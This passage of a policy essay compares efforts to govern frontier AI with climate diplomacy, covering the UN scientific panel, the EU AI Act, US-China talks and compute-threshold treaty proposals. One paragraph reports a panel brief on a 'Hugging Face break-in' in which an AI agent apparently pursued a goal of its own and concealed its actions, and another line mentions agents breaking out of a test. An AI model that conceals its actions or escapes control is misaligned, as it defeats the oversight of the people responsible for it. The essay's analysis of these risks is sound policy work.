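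| Free riding | The leading states agree first, mainly on dangers to themselves, and limits without monitoring or penalties collapse once they become expensive | Expensive limits that last for years without either, or a state that keeps slowing its developers while its rival races |
| Organised opposition | A country's position follows changes of government and the wishes of its leading developers, even when the evidence and its rivals' behaviour stay the same | An American government that binds developers against their united opposition, or a position that survives several changes of party |
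| The regime works without binding | Repeated talks, shared tests and published plans lead to stricter commitments in each round | Commitments that stay flat or loosen over several rounds |

The time limit in the first row is rough, but without one no outcome could count against the prediction. The prediction's defenders should also say beforehand how many deaths or how much damage would qualify as a disaster. Otherwise, they could dismiss any disaster that didn't lead to an agreement as too small.

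The last prediction depends on Hale's mechanism, in which each country's effort makes the next country's effort easier. That could hold for safety research. If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every other laboratory can use it. It probably does not hold for restraint, because a state that holds back makes racing more rewarding for its rival. Restraint by one state could therefore make others less likely to hold back, whereas each country that built wind turbines made it easier for others to do the same.

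The organised-opposition explanation predicts that large developers will accept audits and resist caps on training. An established company can afford auditors more easily than a small competitor can, so it may gain from mandatory audits. A cap would stop the company from developing the product it hopes to sell next.

### How far AI scientists agree

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a rough counterpart to the IPCC. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their Preliminary Report of July 2026 covered topics from the economy to child safety, and a full report will follow in 2027. The United Nations (2026) quoted Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the panel, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also counted more than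 40 frameworks and ethical guidelines for AI, and found that hardly anyone had tested whether they work.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they do not approve the panel's text this way. A group of states therefore cannot hold up a panel report by withholding agreement, as happened in Addis Ababa. However, no state has endorsed the panel's findings either, so the US government can ignore the panel without contradicting anything its delegates signed.

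*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026) summarises the brief on the Hugging Face break-in that the panel published on 21 September. The panel's members concluded that three conditions for loss of control were all present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. They thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic security, but they were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

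The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Governments similarly agreed in the UNFCCC that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. The same treaty set no firm emissions target, so governments can agree to a precautionary principle while committing to very little action.

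The other main assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Its first edition, in January 2025, had contributions from 33 countries, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), and a second followed in February 2026. Because Bengio leads both bodies, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent groups would be. In the first edition, some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the result could be so bad. With views this divided, counting abstracts could not show a consensus like the 97% found for climate change.

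Members of the UN panel also disagree in public, at least about tone. Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind said at the September event that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). She had been asked about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by 2030. Bengio wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

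Knowledge about AI is almost the reverse of climate science in 1990, when scientists had the theory but had not yet detected human-caused warming. AI researchers have watched agents break out of a test, but they have no theory for calculating what more capable agents will do. They also have no single quantity, like climate sensitivity, that they could put a range around.

### What governments have done so far

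The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It is a forum for discussion and cannot adopt rules. UN News (2026) reported that António Guterres had told governments a few days before the meeting not to wait.

After the summer's incidents, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared on 21 September that AI must remain under human direction and control. They called on states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The declaration is ambitious but not binding. Neither Finland nor Norway hosts a leading frontier developer, so strict rules would burden them little, as with the small islands in climate talks.

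The European Union has gone furthest with binding law. Its AI Act classifies a model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train as posing systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from these developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The law covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it resembles the carbon border charge more than a treaty. A free-rider theorist can point out that most of the cost falls on American and Chinese companies. Still, the EU adopted the law in 2024, before anything like the Hugging Face break-in had happened.

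*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI by 24 September. The next day the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the Chinese text calls the subject AI.

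US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). This may be harder than it sounds. Hatz cites a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies takes a great deal of trust because each side risks exposing its secrets.

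President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the American account describes a wider promise. But nobody has explained which operations count as major, or whether an officer must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has said how it would monitor the other.

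Trump announced the following day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, and at the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

None of this binds either state to limit anything, which is what the illegible-harm explanation predicts after incidents that hurt so few people. The weaker form of the free-riding explanation also predicts this, since alerting a rival to a runaway agent requires little sacrifice and protects both states. Trump's change of tone is harder to match to one explanation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that growing technology outages had led him to replace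 the White House cyber director, and that voters from both parties had just shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unrestricted data centre building. The outages would support the first explanation and the elections the third.

Domestic policy remains voluntary, although CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The best early test of the view that regimes work without binding states will be whether the next rounds of the dialogue produce a shared testing method or only an announcement of more talks.

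### Proposals that borrow from climate diplomacy

Under a Paris-style framework, each state would write its own plan for frontier AI, report on it and submit a new one every few years. Some researchers prefer a framework convention like the UNFCCC, in which states agree on principles first and add specific duties later. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a system centred on the UN and based on broad consensus. Its contributors include Alibaba, Tencent and several foreign academics.

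A loose framework is the most likely to include both leading states. But the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle would be too slow for AI, and a consensus rule would let states with no frontier developers veto decisions. Universal membership also matters less for AI than for emissions, because nine-tenths of the computing power is in two countries.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a stricter treaty that would apply once a developer's training run exceeded a set amount of computation. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit the model, the developer's security and its management, and could order a pause. Choosing that threshold is difficult. The proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand, and President Biden's executive order required reports only above 10²⁶.

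States would also have to lower the threshold over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within two years to cover the same ability. One proposal has states meet at least once a year to revise it, and other researchers think states may need to do so every couple of months. The threshold is as much a convention as 1.5°C, but an inspector can still use it to know what to look for.

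Audits can also be inconclusive, because a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may not be dangerous. The researcher Luca Righetti therefore suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with AI help. The trial by Hong and colleagues came fairly close to this, but its result was too imprecise to be persuasive. Others would require developers to show that a model is safe before they continue.

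Finke focuses on how states would leave an agreement. He assumes that China and NATO members have capped the computing power used to train AI, and that none can shut down another's data centres. Reputation would then be the main reason to comply. He recommends a fixed term during which a new organisation works out when members can safely raise the cap, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest large data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started catching up.

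That is a third of the notice period under the Paris Agreement, and Canada's exit from Kyoto shows how little a short notice period burdens a state that has decided to leave. Finke would reply that governments won't sign an agreement that traps them while a rival pulls ahead. He also mentions a way to penalise leaving, in which members hold the keys to one another's AI data centres and can stop them by withholding a key. This is the kind of penalty Barrett looked for in climate treaties, because members could aim it at a single offender. It would also require governments to give a rival power over computers they may use for defence.

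A milder version resembles Nordhaus's climate club, with chips in place of tariffs. In the "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stayed out. Members can withhold chips, unlike a stable climate. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China without any treaty, so it could only offer to relax the ban. Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the chips they are allowed to buy, because China is building its own, so the offer is losing value.

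Another group would prepare for a crisis. Their historical model is 1944 to 1951, when the atomic bomb made governments consider ideas that would otherwise have seemed naive. The American Baruch Plan would have had an international body take over all dangerous nuclear work. It failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

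Having a draft agreement ready when a disaster comes is not enough, because the draft must also look fair to whichever state is behind. Export controls preserve the American lead, which China resents. A cap on computing would erode that lead, since China could reach the cap within months while American developers waited there, so the United States has the most to lose by signing. States can at least settle easier matters in advance, such as what counts as an incident and whom to call. The channel between the United States and China is a start.

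### Objections to the climate comparison

Many researchers think nuclear weapons are the better precedent, because two rivals are competing for a strategic advantage and a single failure could be catastrophic. Others reject the nuclear comparison too, because AI is useful throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and software is much harder to detect than a reactor. Hatz answers that an analogy can be valuable even where it fails, because it can show that a policy won't transfer. The climate comparison can be useful for the same reason.

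A more serious objection is that preventing an AI catastrophe may be more like eradicating smallpox than cutting emissions. Half the emission cuts bring roughly half the benefit, but one country with a surviving smallpox outbreak could undo everyone else's work. Barrett himself drew this distinction between kinds of global problem. If AI risk is like smallpox in this way, an agreement between the United States and China would be a good beginning, but it would protect people only until cheaper methods let a third country or a criminal group train a dangerous model.

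This objection and most of the treaty proposals apply to sudden catastrophes. Scholefield and colleagues leave out risks to jobs and equality because the treaties they review do not directly apply to those risks. These are the AI harms that most resemble climate change, and nobody knows what quantity a treaty on them would limit.
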